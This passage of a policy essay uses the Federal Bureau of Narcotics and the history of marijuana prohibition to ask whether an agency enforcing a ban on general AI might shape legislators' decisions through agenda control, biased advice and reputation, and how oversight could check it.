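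Calls to control cannabis predated the Bureau. According to Musto's *The 1937 Marihuana Tax Act*, in the years before the Harrison Act, drug companies objected to a proposal to include cannabis in federal drug legislation. Alexander Lambert, a physician at Bellevue Hospital in New York, replied that some of his patients used it habitually. Neither side denied that cannabis was a very small part of drug abuse, and Congress left it out of the Act. Many states then banned it.

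In its first years the Bureau did not want responsibility for marijuana. *The Marijuana Conviction* (Bonnie and Whitebread, 1974) explains that Bureau officials doubted whether a federal law would be constitutional and feared the political influence of the drug companies. The Bureau instead urged the states to adopt the Uniform Narcotic Drug Act, a model law with an optional section on cannabis. The book adds that the officials had no philosophical or scientific doubts about prohibition, and that Anslinger kept open the possibility of a federal law "at the appropriate time".

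The Federal Bureau of Narcotics asked the 48 states to control marijuana themselves, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted more work. The historian William McAllister writes in *Howard S. Becker, Outsiders*, a discussion of Becker's book on his website *Longstanding Misconceptions and Inaccuracies about the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937*, that Anslinger and other officials repeatedly presented the state laws as a way to make a federal one unnecessary. In its annual report for 1931, the Bureau also played down the chance that marijuana use would grow much.

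The federal position changed in about 1935. In *Taxation of Marihuana* (1937), Clinton Hester, a Treasury lawyer, told the House Committee on Ways and Means that his department had studied the drug for two years. In 1936 the Bureau began hinting publicly that the country needed a federal law. A treaty might have given Congress a firmer constitutional basis for one, but the United States had already failed to reach a marijuana agreement with its North American neighbours.

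The Treasury's lawyers solved the constitutional problem with a tax that almost nobody would pay. Doctors, growers and dealers could register for a small annual fee and then pay $1 an ounce when they acquired the drug, while anyone unregistered had to pay $100. The lawyers took the idea from the National Firearms Act of 1934, which taxed the transfer of a machine gun at $200. The Supreme Court upheld that law at the end of March 1937, and the marijuana bill reached Congress about two weeks later. The ruling helps explain why the bill appeared then, but not why the Treasury had started work on the problem two years earlier.

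### Anslinger's testimony and Woodward's objection

The House committee held hearings on five mornings in April and May 1937. Anslinger told its members about the Assassins, an old Persian order whose name he traced to hashish (quoted in Fisher, 2021, *Racial Myths of the Cannabis War*). He dated the order to a thousand years before Christ, about two thousand years too early. He also described recent murders that he attributed to marijuana, including those by Victor Licata, a young Florida man who had killed his family with an axe in 1933. Licata had a serious mental illness, and the police had tried to have him committed before the killings.

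When a congressman asked whether marijuana users moved on to heroin, opium or cocaine, Anslinger replied that he had "not heard of a case of that kind", though he later said the opposite.

The Federal Bureau of Narcotics, which would enforce the law, presented most of the scientific evidence at the hearings, and the Public Health Service gave no statement, according to an account in the online Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. The committee therefore relied on an interested party to describe the danger, although it could easily have called other witnesses.

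William Woodward, the legislative counsel of the American Medical Association, objected on the last morning of the hearings that the committee had not heard from the relevant agencies. Marijuana was said to cause crime, but nobody from the Bureau of Prisons had testified about how many prisoners used it. Children were said to be smoking it, but nobody had come from the Children's Bureau. Woodward complained that the Treasury had prepared the bill in secret for two years without consulting doctors, and he thought the states could deal with the problem under their existing laws. He also objected to the word "marihuana", because doctors who knew the drug as cannabis might not realise that the bill concerned them. According to ProCon, he described the drug as largely an unknown quantity that might still have important medical uses.

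Woodward did not defend marijuana smoking or oppose drug laws, and he had helped draft the Uniform Act. The AMA did have an interest in the outcome, since its members would have to pay the tax and fill in the forms. His questions were still good ones, but the committee mostly answered them by questioning his motives. *The Marihuana Tax Act of 1937*, Musto's 1972 article, offers a political reason. The AMA had recently fought President Roosevelt's attempt to put health insurance into the Social Security Act, which had damaged its standing with the Democratic majority. McAllister's commentary on the article, *David Musto, “The Marihuana Tax Act of 1937”*, repeats this explanation.

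During the House debate, a member asked whether the American Medical Association (AMA) supported the bill. Fred Vinson, who sat on the committee that had heard Woodward, wrongly said that it did. In July, the AMA protested again in a letter to the Senate about the bill's effect on the medical use of cannabis (American Medical Association, 1937). A subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Finance held a hearing on the bill on 12 July (*Taxation of Marihuana*, 1937). Roosevelt signed the law in August, and it took effect on 1 October.

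### Becker's moral entrepreneurs

In *Outsiders* (1963), Becker examined how societies come to label some people as deviant. He argued that an act becomes deviant when somebody makes a rule against it, and that rules need promoters, whom he called moral entrepreneurs. They draw attention to a supposed evil, find allies among other organisations and win over the public. Becker thought the Bureau had done all of this in its campaign against marijuana, overcoming public indifference until Congress acted.

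His evidence came mainly from magazines. In an index of American periodicals, he found four articles on marijuana between July 1935 and June 1937, and 17 in the next two years. Ten of the 17 either credited the Bureau for facts and figures or used material it had already published. Several retold the Licata murders. Anslinger himself co-wrote one of the best-known articles, "Marijuana, Assassin of Youth", published in July 1937.

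These articles show that the Bureau fed stories to the press, but most of them came too late to help pass the law. McAllister points out that only four appeared while the Treasury was drafting the bill and Congress was considering it. This timing is a more serious problem for Becker than the small number of articles. McAllister compares the total of 21 with the more than 200,000 items in the index over the same four years, but almost any single subject would be a tiny share of everything that American magazines published. The index also left out most of the local newspapers, where people would have read about nearby crimes.

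The Bureau's files were still closed, and Becker admitted that it was difficult to know what its officials wanted. He assumed only that they "perceived an area of wrongdoing" that belonged in their jurisdiction and moved to put it there, which could be true whether they were sincere or ambitious.

Elsewhere in the book, Becker distinguished the people who campaign for a rule from those who later enforce it. He argued that an enforcer may care little about what the rule says but still need it to exist because it provides a job. He noticed that enforcement agencies asking for money tend to say both that their work is succeeding, to show that earlier budgets were well spent, and that the problem is as bad as ever, to justify the next budget. McAllister found that Anslinger did something similar, reporting that drug use was rising when he wanted more money or legal power, and that the Bureau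 had brought it down when he feared criticism or a budget cut.

This is some of the best evidence that the Bureau's leaders connected what they said about drugs with the Bureau's funding. It does not show that they favoured the marijuana law for the sake of funding, because Anslinger adjusted his account of other drugs in the same way.

### Dickson's budget thesis

Dickson published *Bureaucracy and Morality* in *Social Problems* in 1968. He accepted that the Bureau had promoted the law, but thought that Becker had misread its reasons. The Bureau's appropriation had fallen from about $1.7 million in fiscal year 1932 to $1.5 million in 1933, $1.4 million in 1934 and a little over $1.2 million in both 1935 and 1936. In a passage reproduced in Schaffer Library of Drug Policy's *Harry Anslinger & the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937*, Dickson wrote that a moral crusader should have been pleased in 1936,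 because every state by then had some legal control over marijuana, while a bureaucrat would have seen a budget close to its lowest level in more than a decade.

Dickson argued that the Bureau reacted as any organisation would and "tried to appear more necessary". As further evidence, he noted that the Bureau used publicity to build support for its new powers after it had obtained them, whereas a crusader would have aroused the public before asking for a law.

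Consumer prices were about the same in 1936 as in 1932, so the cuts left the Bureau able to buy roughly a quarter less. Dickson attributed part of the reduction to the general state of the economy. But total federal spending rose by about three quarters over the same years, much of it for relief and public works, so the Bureau's share fell.

Anslinger may have worried more about the Bureau's survival than its size. In 1936 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau supported a plan to merge the Treasury's enforcement agencies, including the Bureau, under the Secret Service. The plan failed, but it gave Anslinger a reason to look for work that would make the Bureau distinctive. That motive would be self-interested even if he never expected marijuana to bring the Bureau more money.

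Dickson's inference from the publicity is weaker. An agency that had just received a new criminal law to enforce would want to publicize it, whatever its reasons for supporting the law. A crusade can also continue after Congress votes, so Anslinger could have believed everything he said about marijuana and still have said most of it after the vote.

If the Bureau wanted the law in order to get a larger budget, it did not get one. Its appropriation was about $1.3 million in 1937 and stayed close to that figure until 1943. Consumer prices rose by about a fifth in those six years, so the budget shrank in real terms while the Bureau had an additional drug to police.

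The flat budget weakens Dickson's account of motive by removing its most obvious support, but does not disprove it. Officials can hope for a reward and not get it, and the law might have prevented further cuts. Dickson's remaining evidence is that the budget reached its low point at about the time the Treasury changed its position. He cited no letter or budget request in which Anslinger linked marijuana to the appropriation.

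### Pressure from outside the Bureau

Musto, who had read some of the Bureau's records and spoken to Anslinger, thought the demand for a federal law came from local officials. He described how police chiefs, mayors and governors from Louisiana to California asked Washington to act. During the Depression, many people in those states resented Mexican immigrants, whom they associated with marijuana and accused of taking jobs. The Treasury supported the law partly to satisfy them. Musto concluded that the Bureau "does not appear to have created the marihuana scare".

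Anslinger gave his interviews about 35 years after the events, and no transcript survives. He had an obvious interest in saying that others had pushed him into supporting the law. McAllister accepts that there was pressure from below but doubts that it was the main cause, since Musto found only a few more published complaints than earlier writers had.

Fisher argues that the first American laws against marijuana, like those against opium and cocaine, were not about the minorities that people associated with the drugs. If he is right, racial hostility was not what first led states to ban marijuana, though it may still have mattered in 1937.

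The sociologists John Galliher and Allynn Walker found little sign of a national panic or of a large campaign by the Bureau before the vote in *The Puzzle of the Social Origins of the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937* (1977). Jerome Himmelstein found in *The Strange Career of Marihuana* (1983) that most of the public had paid little attention to the drug. These findings count against Becker's view that the Bureau had aroused the public, and they limit Musto's explanation to officials in some southern and western states.

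However, a small agency could have had a large influence if few people cared. The congressmen had no strong views and heard one organised account of the danger. Alfred Lindesmith, a sociologist at Indiana University, wrote in a 1975 essay that Congress acted "largely at the urging" of the Bureau, though he had spent decades arguing with Anslinger and had personal reasons to blame it. A history in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy is more cautious and describes the view that the Bureau was the "villain" of marijuana prohibition as merely popular. By 1937 nearly every state where people used the drug had already banned it, so the Bureau was at most responsible for adding a federal law to state bans it had not started.

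McAllister proposes a different motive, national security. In *What's the Big Idea?*, he argues that historians of domestic policy overlook it because officials often kept such concerns secret and gave less important reasons in public. He applied this argument to Anslinger in a 2019 article on the Tax Act. If officials did hide their main reason, the hearings are a poor guide to why the Treasury wanted the law, and every explanation based on them is less certain.

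### How the Bureau treated its critics

The arguments about 1937 concern an agency gaining a new prohibition. The Bureau's later conduct is more relevant to the worry about a ban on general AI, because by then the Bureau was defending an existing prohibition against people who said marijuana was less dangerous than Congress had believed.

In 1944 the LaGuardia Committee, a group of doctors and other experts in New York, published the most thorough American study of marijuana up to that time. Mayor Fiorello La Guardia had asked the New York Academy of Medicine for it in the late 1930s. Six police officers spent months visiting places where people smoked the drug, and researchers gave it to 77 people under observation in hospital. The committee reported that marijuana did not lead to addiction in the medical sense, cause serious crime or lead users to morphine or heroin. It called the publicity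 about the drug's catastrophic effects in New York unfounded.

Anslinger began objecting before the report appeared. After two of the researchers published early results in 1942, the AMA's journal printed a letter from him criticising them. In 1945 the same journal ran an editorial advising officials to "disregard this unscientific, uncritical study", and critics suspected that Anslinger had influenced it. The AMA had complained in 1937 that Congress lacked scientific evidence about marijuana. The study did have weaknesses, since most of its 77 subjects were prisoners, who may not have reacted as other people would. These were a reason to do a better study, but the Bureau did not call for one.

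The Bureau treated Lindesmith as an enemy. He had interviewed opiate addicts in Chicago in the 1930s and concluded that they needed medical treatment rather than prison. John Galliher, David Keys and Michael Elsner later obtained the Bureau's file on him and described it in *Lindesmith v. Anslinger* (1998). In 1939 the Bureau's supervisor in Chicago warned Indiana University, where Lindesmith was a professor, that he had links to a drug-research group the Bureau regarded as criminal. The university kept him on. In 1940 Lindesmith published an attack on official claims about addicts, and a San Francisco judge friendly with the Bureau replied with a long article against him in the same journal.

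Lindesmith's case was about opiates, which made up most of the Bureau's work. If Congress had treated addiction as a disease, doctors would have taken over responsibility for addicts, and the Bureau would have lost much of its purpose. Anslinger also seems to have thought that lenient treatment had failed in the 1920s, when cities closed the clinics that had supplied addicts with drugs. Both motives would have led him to argue with Lindesmith, but neither required him to contact Lindesmith's employer, and doing so could not have shown whether Lindesmith was right.

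The Bureau faced a more powerful critic when the American Bar Association and the AMA set up a joint committee on narcotics in the 1950s. In its 1958 interim report, the committee questioned severe prison sentences and suggested an experimental outpatient clinic for addicts. Anslinger formed his own advisory committee, and the Bureau published its reply as *Comments on Narcotic Drugs*, a title almost identical to that of the joint committee's report. Contributors defended harsh penalties and questioned the competence of the joint committee's members. Indiana University Press published the joint committee's work in 1961 with an introduction by Lindesmith.

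In each of these disputes, the Bureau tried to discredit the people who produced unwelcome evidence instead of saying what findings would change its advice.

### The penalties of 1951 and 1956

The Bureau also helped make the marijuana law harsher. The Boggs Act of 1951 set minimum prison sentences for federal drug offences and treated marijuana the same as heroin. A first offence carried two to five years, and a third carried ten to twenty. The Narcotic Control Act of 1956 raised the minimum for a first sale to five years and allowed juries to impose the death penalty for selling heroin to a minor. Anslinger supported both laws and told Congress that judges' light sentences encouraged the trade.

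As the argument that marijuana caused violence lost ground, Anslinger replaced it with another that supported the same policy. In 1937 he had said that marijuana led to violence and that its users did not move on to heroin. In 1951 he told Congress that many young heroin addicts had started with marijuana, and in 1955 he said that prolonged use "does lead to heroin addiction". Heroin use among young people in large cities had grown after the war, so new evidence could have justified the change. But finding that heroin users had smoked marijuana first does not show that marijuana was the cause, and the LaGuardia Committee had looked for such a link and found none.

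Congress heard little from the other side. King's *The Drug Hang Up, America's Fifty-Year Folly* describes how the Senate subcommittee whose work led to the 1956 law gave critics a day and a half. It heard them in New York, although most of the witnesses came from Washington. King notes that hearings outside the capital usually drew less attention from officials and the national press. The senators, not the Bureau, controlled the schedule. Many of them wanted tougher sentences anyway after a wave of alarm about teenage addicts, so it is hard to say how much difference Anslinger made.

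The 1956 law did benefit the Bureau, though the gains were in power rather than money. Its agents gained clear authority to carry guns and to make some arrests without a warrant, and long minimum sentences made it easier to persuade suspects to become informers. An official who sincerely wanted to stop the drug trade would have wanted these powers as much as an ambitious one.

The Bureau had been the main federal authority on marijuana for more than 25 years by the time outside experts reviewed its claims. In November 1963, the year after Anslinger retired, a presidential commission distinguished marijuana sharply from addictive drugs and rejected the Bureau's view that high minimum sentences were an effective deterrent. The commission also criticised both officials and scientists for producing so little reliable knowledge, according to a history in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy.

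### The merger of 1968

In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson merged the Bureau with a smaller health department agency that policed stimulants, sedatives and LSD, forming the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs in the Justice Department. The old Bureau had little bargaining power because investigators were uncovering serious corruption among its New York agents.

The new agency's 1971 budget was about $43 million, more than fourteen times that of the former Bureau, according to a 1977 book excerpted by Past Daily. In 1970 a congressional committee asked the agency's director why arrests had fallen even though his budget had grown by half. He pointed to the street value of the heroin his agents had seized, and the committee recommended another increase. This is close to what Niskanen would have predicted, but the agency won the money by talking about heroin, and marijuana had little to do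 with it.

The prohibition outlasted the Bureau. The Supreme Court struck down a central part of the Tax Act in 1969, and Congress replaced the law in 1970 with one that still banned marijuana. The new law dropped most of the minimum sentences and reduced a first offence of simple possession to a misdemeanour. The absence of Anslinger's Bureau was probably not the main reason for the lighter penalties, because by then many middle-class students were smoking marijuana and their parents did not want them in prison. But Congress kept the ban without the Bureau, which makes it difficult to argue that the Bureau alone had kept it in place.

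Of the three motives, money has the least support. The timing of the budget cuts fits Dickson's theory, but the Bureau had first tried to leave marijuana to the states, and it received no more money after 1937. Opiates took up most of its annual reports throughout the 1930s, so it would have had plenty to do if marijuana had been legal. Outside pressure, together with the belief in prohibition that Anslinger and his colleagues already held, better explains the decision of 1935 to 1937. But pressure does not explain why the Bureau attacked scientists and reformers over the next two decades. Belief best explains those attacks, along with a concern for the Bureau's reputation and authority that is hard to separate from it. Anslinger had staked his reputation on the danger of marijuana, and admitting a mistake would have damaged his credibility on every other drug.

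The Bureau fought hard for marijuana prohibition even though it could have survived without it, because it also enforced the laws against heroin. An agency that enforced only a ban on general AI would have no other prohibition to justify its existence.

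## How an agency can shape a decision it does not make

Congress could have legalised marijuana at any time, whatever the Federal Bureau of Narcotics wanted, and a legislature would probably make the final decision on a ban on general AI too. But the agency enforcing the ban could influence that decision if it controlled which changes legislators voted on, or if it supplied most of what they knew about the danger.

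### Proposal power and the fallback

Proposal power is the ability to decide which changes the sponsor gets to vote on. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models it with local school budgets in mind. In many American districts, officials propose a budget and residents can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the district gets a fallback fixed by law, such as last year's budget or no money at all. Residents therefore compare the proposal with the fallback, not with their preferred budget, so officials can ask for more when the fallback is worse.

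To apply the model to a compute threshold, let 24 stand for 10²⁴ operations, 25 for 10²⁵, and so on. Suppose the current threshold is 24, which the agency prefers, and the legislature wants 26. Suppose also that the legislature judges a threshold only by its distance from 26, so it likes 25 and 27 equally. If only the agency can propose a change, it proposes nothing, and the threshold stays at a hundredth of what the legislature wants.

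An expiry date does not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose the rule lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, leaving no limit at all, which the legislature dislikes as much as a threshold of 30. Since the legislature prefers 26, it would accept anything from 22 to 30 over letting the rule lapse, so the agency can propose 24 and get it again.

A milder fallback would weaken the agency more. If the rule reverted to 27 on expiry, the legislature would accept only thresholds from 25 to 27, so the agency could get no lower than 25. The table also shows what would happen if the agency wanted a stricter rule than the one in force.

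| Fallback | Legislature accepts | Agency that wants 24 gets | Agency that wants 22 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (the rule stays in force) | 24 to 28 | 24 | 24 |
| 26 | 26 only | 26 | 26 |
| 27 | 25 to 27 | 25 | 25 |
| 30 (no limit) | 22 to 30 | 24 | 22 |

If the rule had no expiry date, an agency that wanted a limit of 10^22 would have to accept 10^24. If the rule expired and the fallback was no limit at all, the agency could get 10^22. The expiry date, though meant to loosen the ban, would then have made it a hundred times stricter.

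Romer and Rosenthal similarly warned about "sunset" bills before Congress in the 1970s, which would have required federal programmes to be justified from zero every five years. They suggested, more tentatively than in the rest of their paper, that the bills could strengthen agencies whose work most legislators would not want to lose, especially if the reviews overwhelmed the committees. As long as agencies kept the power to propose, a fallback budget above zero would control their budgets better.

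If legislators can amend the agency's proposal, they change it to 26. But they can't amend anything until the agency makes a proposal, so an agency that controls whether the question comes up can keep 24 by proposing nothing. Once the rule has an expiry date, proposing nothing leads to no limit, which the agency likes even less than 26. It therefore has to ask for a renewal, which the legislature can amend. In this example, legislators need both the expiry date and the right to amend to get 26.

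In practice, legislators can usually introduce their own bills, so an agency rarely has complete proposal power. A committee that favours the ban could give the agency much the same power by refusing to bring those bills to a vote. Romer and Rosenthal thought there was probably some truth in Niskanen's idea that the legislators who most favour a programme control the agenda for it. An agency might also have the power to set the threshold itself, as some of the AI drafts provide, so legislators would have to pass a law to overrule it.

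The example assumes that the threshold is the only issue, that the agency knows what the legislature will accept, and that legislators vote once, for or against. In practice they could trade a lower threshold for lighter penalties, or reject the first proposal and wait for a second. An agency unsure of their views would also be more careful, perhaps asking for 23 when it wanted 22, since a failed proposal would leave it with no limit. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, a follow-up by Romer and Rosenthal (1979), covers uncertain turnout and a series of votes.

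Legislators may also vote strategically, choosing a worse option in an early round to get a better final result. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* disputes many theorists' conclusion that strategic voting takes away most of an agenda setter's power. Those theorists considered only one kind of agenda, and the order of votes has more influence, even over strategic voters, under other kinds that Congress uses.

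Legislators' beliefs about the danger matter as much as the procedure. If legislators decided that most of the danger had passed, they might prefer a threshold of 29. With an expiry date, the agency could then get no lower than 28, because having no limit would be only one step from what legislators prefer. Without an expiry date, the threshold would still be 24. An expiry date is therefore more useful after legislators have changed their minds, so an agency that wants to keep the ban has a reason to keep them convinced of the danger.

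### Why enforcement figures can support either conclusion

If inspectors caught 40 companies training prohibited systems in a year, the agency could say the threat was growing and the ban was needed. If they caught none, it could say the ban was working and relaxing it would be reckless. Becker noticed drug agencies making both kinds of claim. The two arguments cannot both be good, because if finding violations makes it more likely that a ban is needed, finding none must make it less likely.

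The number of violations an agency finds depends on how many companies break the rules and how many of those its inspectors catch. Twenty cases could mean 20 violations, all of them detected, or 200 violations with a 10 percent chance of detection. An agency that doubled its inspectors might report twice as many cases even if nothing else changed.

Even a perfect count of violations would measure only how much companies want to train large models and how well the agency stops them. It would not show whether the prohibited systems were dangerous, because a company might break the ban to train a harmless model that it expected to be profitable. Tests on models that inspectors seized would be better evidence of danger, and a sponsor could require the agency to publish the results.

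American officials used enforcement evidence in conflicting ways in 2026, after Attorney General Todd Blanche moved state-licensed medical marijuana from Schedule I, the strictest category in federal drug law, to Schedule III. His order credited the states with "robust infrastructure for preventing diversion" into the illegal market. MMJ International Holdings' *Marijuana Rescheduling's Glaring Contradiction* (2026) collects official statements that suggest otherwise. The company is developing cannabis medicines through the ordinary federal approval process, so it has a commercial reason to attack an easier route for others, but the documents it quotes are public.

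The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which now polices marijuana, reported in 2025 that growers in states where cultivation is legal were the main suppliers of illegal markets elsewhere in the country. Eleven days after Blanche's order, the White House drug policy office blamed "lax regulations" in such states and estimated that Oklahoma had grown at least 32 times as much marijuana in 2023 as its licensed patients needed. MMJ also cites the DEA's figure that 66 percent of the marijuana the agency seized in 2024 was in Oklahoma, though the DEA warned that it often seizes the drug in transit.

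Supporters of prohibition can use these figures to argue that legal markets supply illegal trade in other states. Opponents can answer that growers ship marijuana to those states because it is still banned there, which makes the illegal trade partly a result of prohibition. Better figures on diversion would not settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about what would happen if the remaining bans ended.

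### What a sponsor can learn from a biased agency

A sponsor can learn from an agency it knows is biased. Suppose the agency recommends keeping the ban 95 percent of the time if the danger is real and 80 percent of the time if it is not, and the sponsor initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the danger is real. A recommendation to keep the ban raises that probability only to 54 percent, or 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80). A recommendation to relax the ban lowers it to 20 percent, or 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20).

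The political scientist Randall Calvert studied this kind of imperfect advice in 1985. He showed that a rational decision maker may do best to consult advisers who share their leaning, even though this looks like a wish to hear only agreeable opinions. This is because such an adviser's disagreement can be strong enough to change the decision, while a neutral adviser's might not be.

Suppose a cautious legislature is 90 percent sure that general AI is dangerous and will relax the ban only if that figure falls below 50 percent. A neutral adviser who is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the danger is real, could not change the outcome, because advice to relax the ban would lower the figure only to 69 percent. Now suppose an agency recommends keeping the ban 99 percent of the time when the danger is real and 70 percent of the time when it is not. If this agency recommended relaxing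 the ban, the figure would fall to 23 percent, and the legislature would do so.

Bias alone does not make an agency useful in this way. The agency in the first example, with its rates of 95 and 80 percent, would bring the cautious legislature down to 69 percent, the same as the neutral adviser. The second agency does better because it almost never recommends relaxation by mistake. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. She argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn leaders that a policy would turn out badly, which matters when voters will hold them responsible for the mistake.

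Anyone who relies on such an agency may never receive the informative advice. If the danger had passed, the agency in the first example would still recommend keeping the ban four times out of five. Asking it again a year later might not help, because the same bias would probably produce the same answer.

Unexpected advice is also informative only if the agency was free to give the advice people expected. The DEA enforced marijuana's place in Schedule I for decades, but in August 2026 its lawyers argued for moving the drug to Schedule III, according to MMJ International Holdings' *Governments Ill-Fated Marijuana Decision Now Collides With the Street, the Science* (2026). If the DEA were independent, its argument would have been strong evidence that marijuana was less dangerous than the law implied. But the DEA is part of the Justice Department, and the Attorney General had already moved medical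 marijuana to Schedule III, so the argument may show only that the agency followed its superiors.

### A legal duty to oppose legalisation

An agency's advice to keep a ban is uninformative if the law requires the agency to give it. The law requires such advice from the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy, which Congress created in 1988. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role in Federal Drug Control*, the office is responsible for creating, implementing and evaluating the government's drug policies. Its director also has to defend some of those policies.

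Section 1703 of title 21 of the U.S. Code requires the director to "take such actions as necessary to oppose any attempt to legalize" a Schedule I drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved for medical use. The director must also ensure that none of the office's money pays for a study or contract relating to legalisation, even for medical use. Congress enacted the section in 1998 and revived it in 2018 after it lapsed. An online copy of the U.S. Code that its publisher checked in May 2026 still included the duty to oppose legalisation.

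Under the same section, the director is to base policies about harm reduction, such as syringe exchange, on the best available medical and scientific evidence. But for legalisation, Congress fixed the conclusion and barred the office from paying for research that might challenge it. The 2018 law added one limit, which is that the office may not spend money urging people to vote for or against a state or local ballot initiative.

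The duty also made it harder for Congress to check what the office said. In November 2002 one of the office's deputy directors wrote to state prosecutors across the country, asking them to fight "well-financed and deceptive campaigns" to legalise marijuana. He claimed that marijuana was linked to violence and that no credible research suggested it was a medicine. Representative Ron Paul asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, whether the letter was legal and whether it was misleading.

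A member of Congress asked the GAO, Congress's auditor, whether the Office of National Drug Control Policy was misleading people. The GAO found no violation, because Congress had required the office by law to oppose legalisation. In *Application of Anti-Lobbying Laws to the Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2004), the GAO's general counsel wrote that, given this role, "we do not see a need to examine the accuracy" of the individual statements in detail. He added in a footnote that the claims had some support in the research on both sides of the debate.

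Because the office was obeying a law, this case is poor evidence of institutional self-interest and better evidence that a legislature can damage its own source of advice. In April 2025, Representative Dina Titus introduced *H.R. 3082* to repeal both the duty and the ban on research, and the House referred it to committee. Safety+Health reports that her press release cited a 2024 study in which the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine recommended that Congress remove the restrictions so the office could support research on changes in cannabis policy.

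The duty did not prevent the Attorney General from relaxing the law. By 30 October 2026 the DEA had begun approving more than 900 medical marijuana dispensaries (Zimmermann 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*). The duty covers only Schedule I drugs, so it presumably no longer applies to the state-licensed medical marijuana that the order moved out of that schedule.

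Opposing legalisation did not protect the office's budget either. ONDCP (2026) puts its total funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $464 million, which the President's budget for 2027 would cut to $22 million. Most of the cut would come from moving its grant programmes to the Justice and health departments, and funding for the office's own operations would not change. Congress still had to agree, but the proposal shows that a sponsor may consider taking away nearly all the money an agency manages.

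A law creating an AI agency could include a similar duty, perhaps because its sponsors feared that companies would gradually win the agency over. The duty would keep the agency loyal to the ban, but it would also make the agency's advice on whether to keep the ban worthless.

### How a good reputation gives an agency influence

Legislators are more likely to follow an agency that they and their voters trust. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter examined how agencies earn that trust in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of three American departments between 1862 and 1928. He argued that an agency becomes autonomous when it has aims of its own, the ability to carry them out, and a good reputation among many different groups. Politicians then find it politically damaging to refuse what the agency wants, even if they would have chosen something else.

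The Post Office began delivering mail free to farms as an experiment in the 1890s. Farmers liked the service, and Congress made it permanent in 1902. Postal officials later helped win a government savings bank and a parcel service, despite opposition from bankers and private delivery companies. At the Department of Agriculture, the chief chemist, Harvey Wiley, tested food preservatives on volunteers and campaigned with women's clubs and doctors for the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which his own bureau then enforced. The Interior Department never built a comparable reputation, and Carpenter found that it gained much less autonomy.

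These cases are better evidence than the marijuana law of 1937 that an agency can change its own mandate, because Carpenter compared departments that succeeded with one that did not. But the successful departments won new powers by offering things many people wanted, such as cheaper parcel delivery and safer food. An agency may find it harder to use a good reputation to keep an unnecessary prohibition.

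Carpenter's later book on the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), describes a case closer to that of an AI agency. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The agency became famous for it, and in 1962 Congress gave it the power to demand proof that new drugs worked. An AI agency that stopped a training run shortly before a similar system caused a disaster abroad could gain similar standing. Legislators who later wanted to relax the ban would have to contradict an agency whose earlier judgment had proved right.

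A reputation for accuracy can also restrain an agency. If outsiders could see that it had exaggerated the danger, its next warning would have less effect, and officials who cared about being right would have reason to report that the danger had fallen. An agency known mainly for toughness would have much less reason to report this.

### Audits, complaints and rival experts

The main reply to the worry that agencies will mislead their sponsors is that sponsors have other sources of information. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that Congress only appears to neglect oversight. It does few routine inspections, which they called "police patrols", because it relies on "fire alarms", complaints from people an agency has harmed. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, explains that the prospect of such complaints can deter an agency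 from straying from what Congress wants. Congress can also decide whose complaints it will hear by making it easier for certain groups to take part in the agency's decisions.

AI companies have money, lawyers and a direct interest in showing that a ban on general AI is too strict, whereas marijuana smokers in 1937 had no organisation to speak for them. If the agency refused to license a system that had become safe, legislators would quickly hear about it from the companies.

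Bawn points out, however, that the people who raise the alarm are affected by the agency's decisions, so their reports are biased too. Suppose the companies recommend relaxing the ban 95 percent of the time when the danger has passed and 80 percent of the time when it persists. They are then as biased as the agency in the first example, but in the other direction. If the agency recommends keeping the ban and the companies recommend relaxing it, the two recommendations cancel out, and a sponsor that thought there was a 50 percent chance that the danger persists still thinks so.

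The sponsor learns much more if one side departs from its expected position. If the companies agreed with the agency that the ban should stay, the probability of danger would rise to 83 percent. If the agency agreed with the companies that the ban should end, the probability would fall to 17 percent. These figures assume that the two sides err independently, which would not hold if both relied on the same faulty test.

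Complaints also work only if legislators respond to them. Hall and Miler (2008) note that scholars know much more about the procedures Congress uses to control agencies than about when individual legislators decide to intervene. A legislator might ignore an accurate complaint because the subject is too technical or defending an AI company is unpopular.

There is some evidence that oversight works. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* concludes that it significantly affects what agencies do, although he thinks Congress is badly organised for the task. In an earlier study, published in 1982, Barry Weingast and Mark Moran examined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection and competition agency that critics in the late 1970s accused of going far beyond what Congress wanted. They compared the FTC's decisions with the preferences of the senators who oversaw it, and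 found that the agency had been following its Senate subcommittee, which had favoured aggressive regulation until its membership changed.

Their result suggests that an agency can look out of control when it is obeying particular legislators. If an AI agency defended a ban that most of the legislature wanted to relax, the cause might be a committee that controlled its budget and still supported the ban. Replacing the agency's leaders would then do little good. But a match between the agency's preferences and the committee's does not prove who influenced whom, since senators who want strict regulation may also seek seats on the committee that oversees it.

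*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a long disagreement among scholars. Some assume that expert agencies will use what they know to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision means giving it up. Others assume that oversight is enough to prevent this. Which assumption holds for an agency enforcing AI prohibitions would depend on how well legislators could check what it told them.

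Legislators could hire experts of their own, but a second adviser can make the first less truthful. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader who can consult a well-informed adviser with a strong bias, a less informed one who shares the leader's aims, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do better to drop the less informed one, because this keeps the informed adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader should replace the informed adviser. A legislature that set up a rival panel could therefore make its AI agency less candid, even if every member of the panel was honest.

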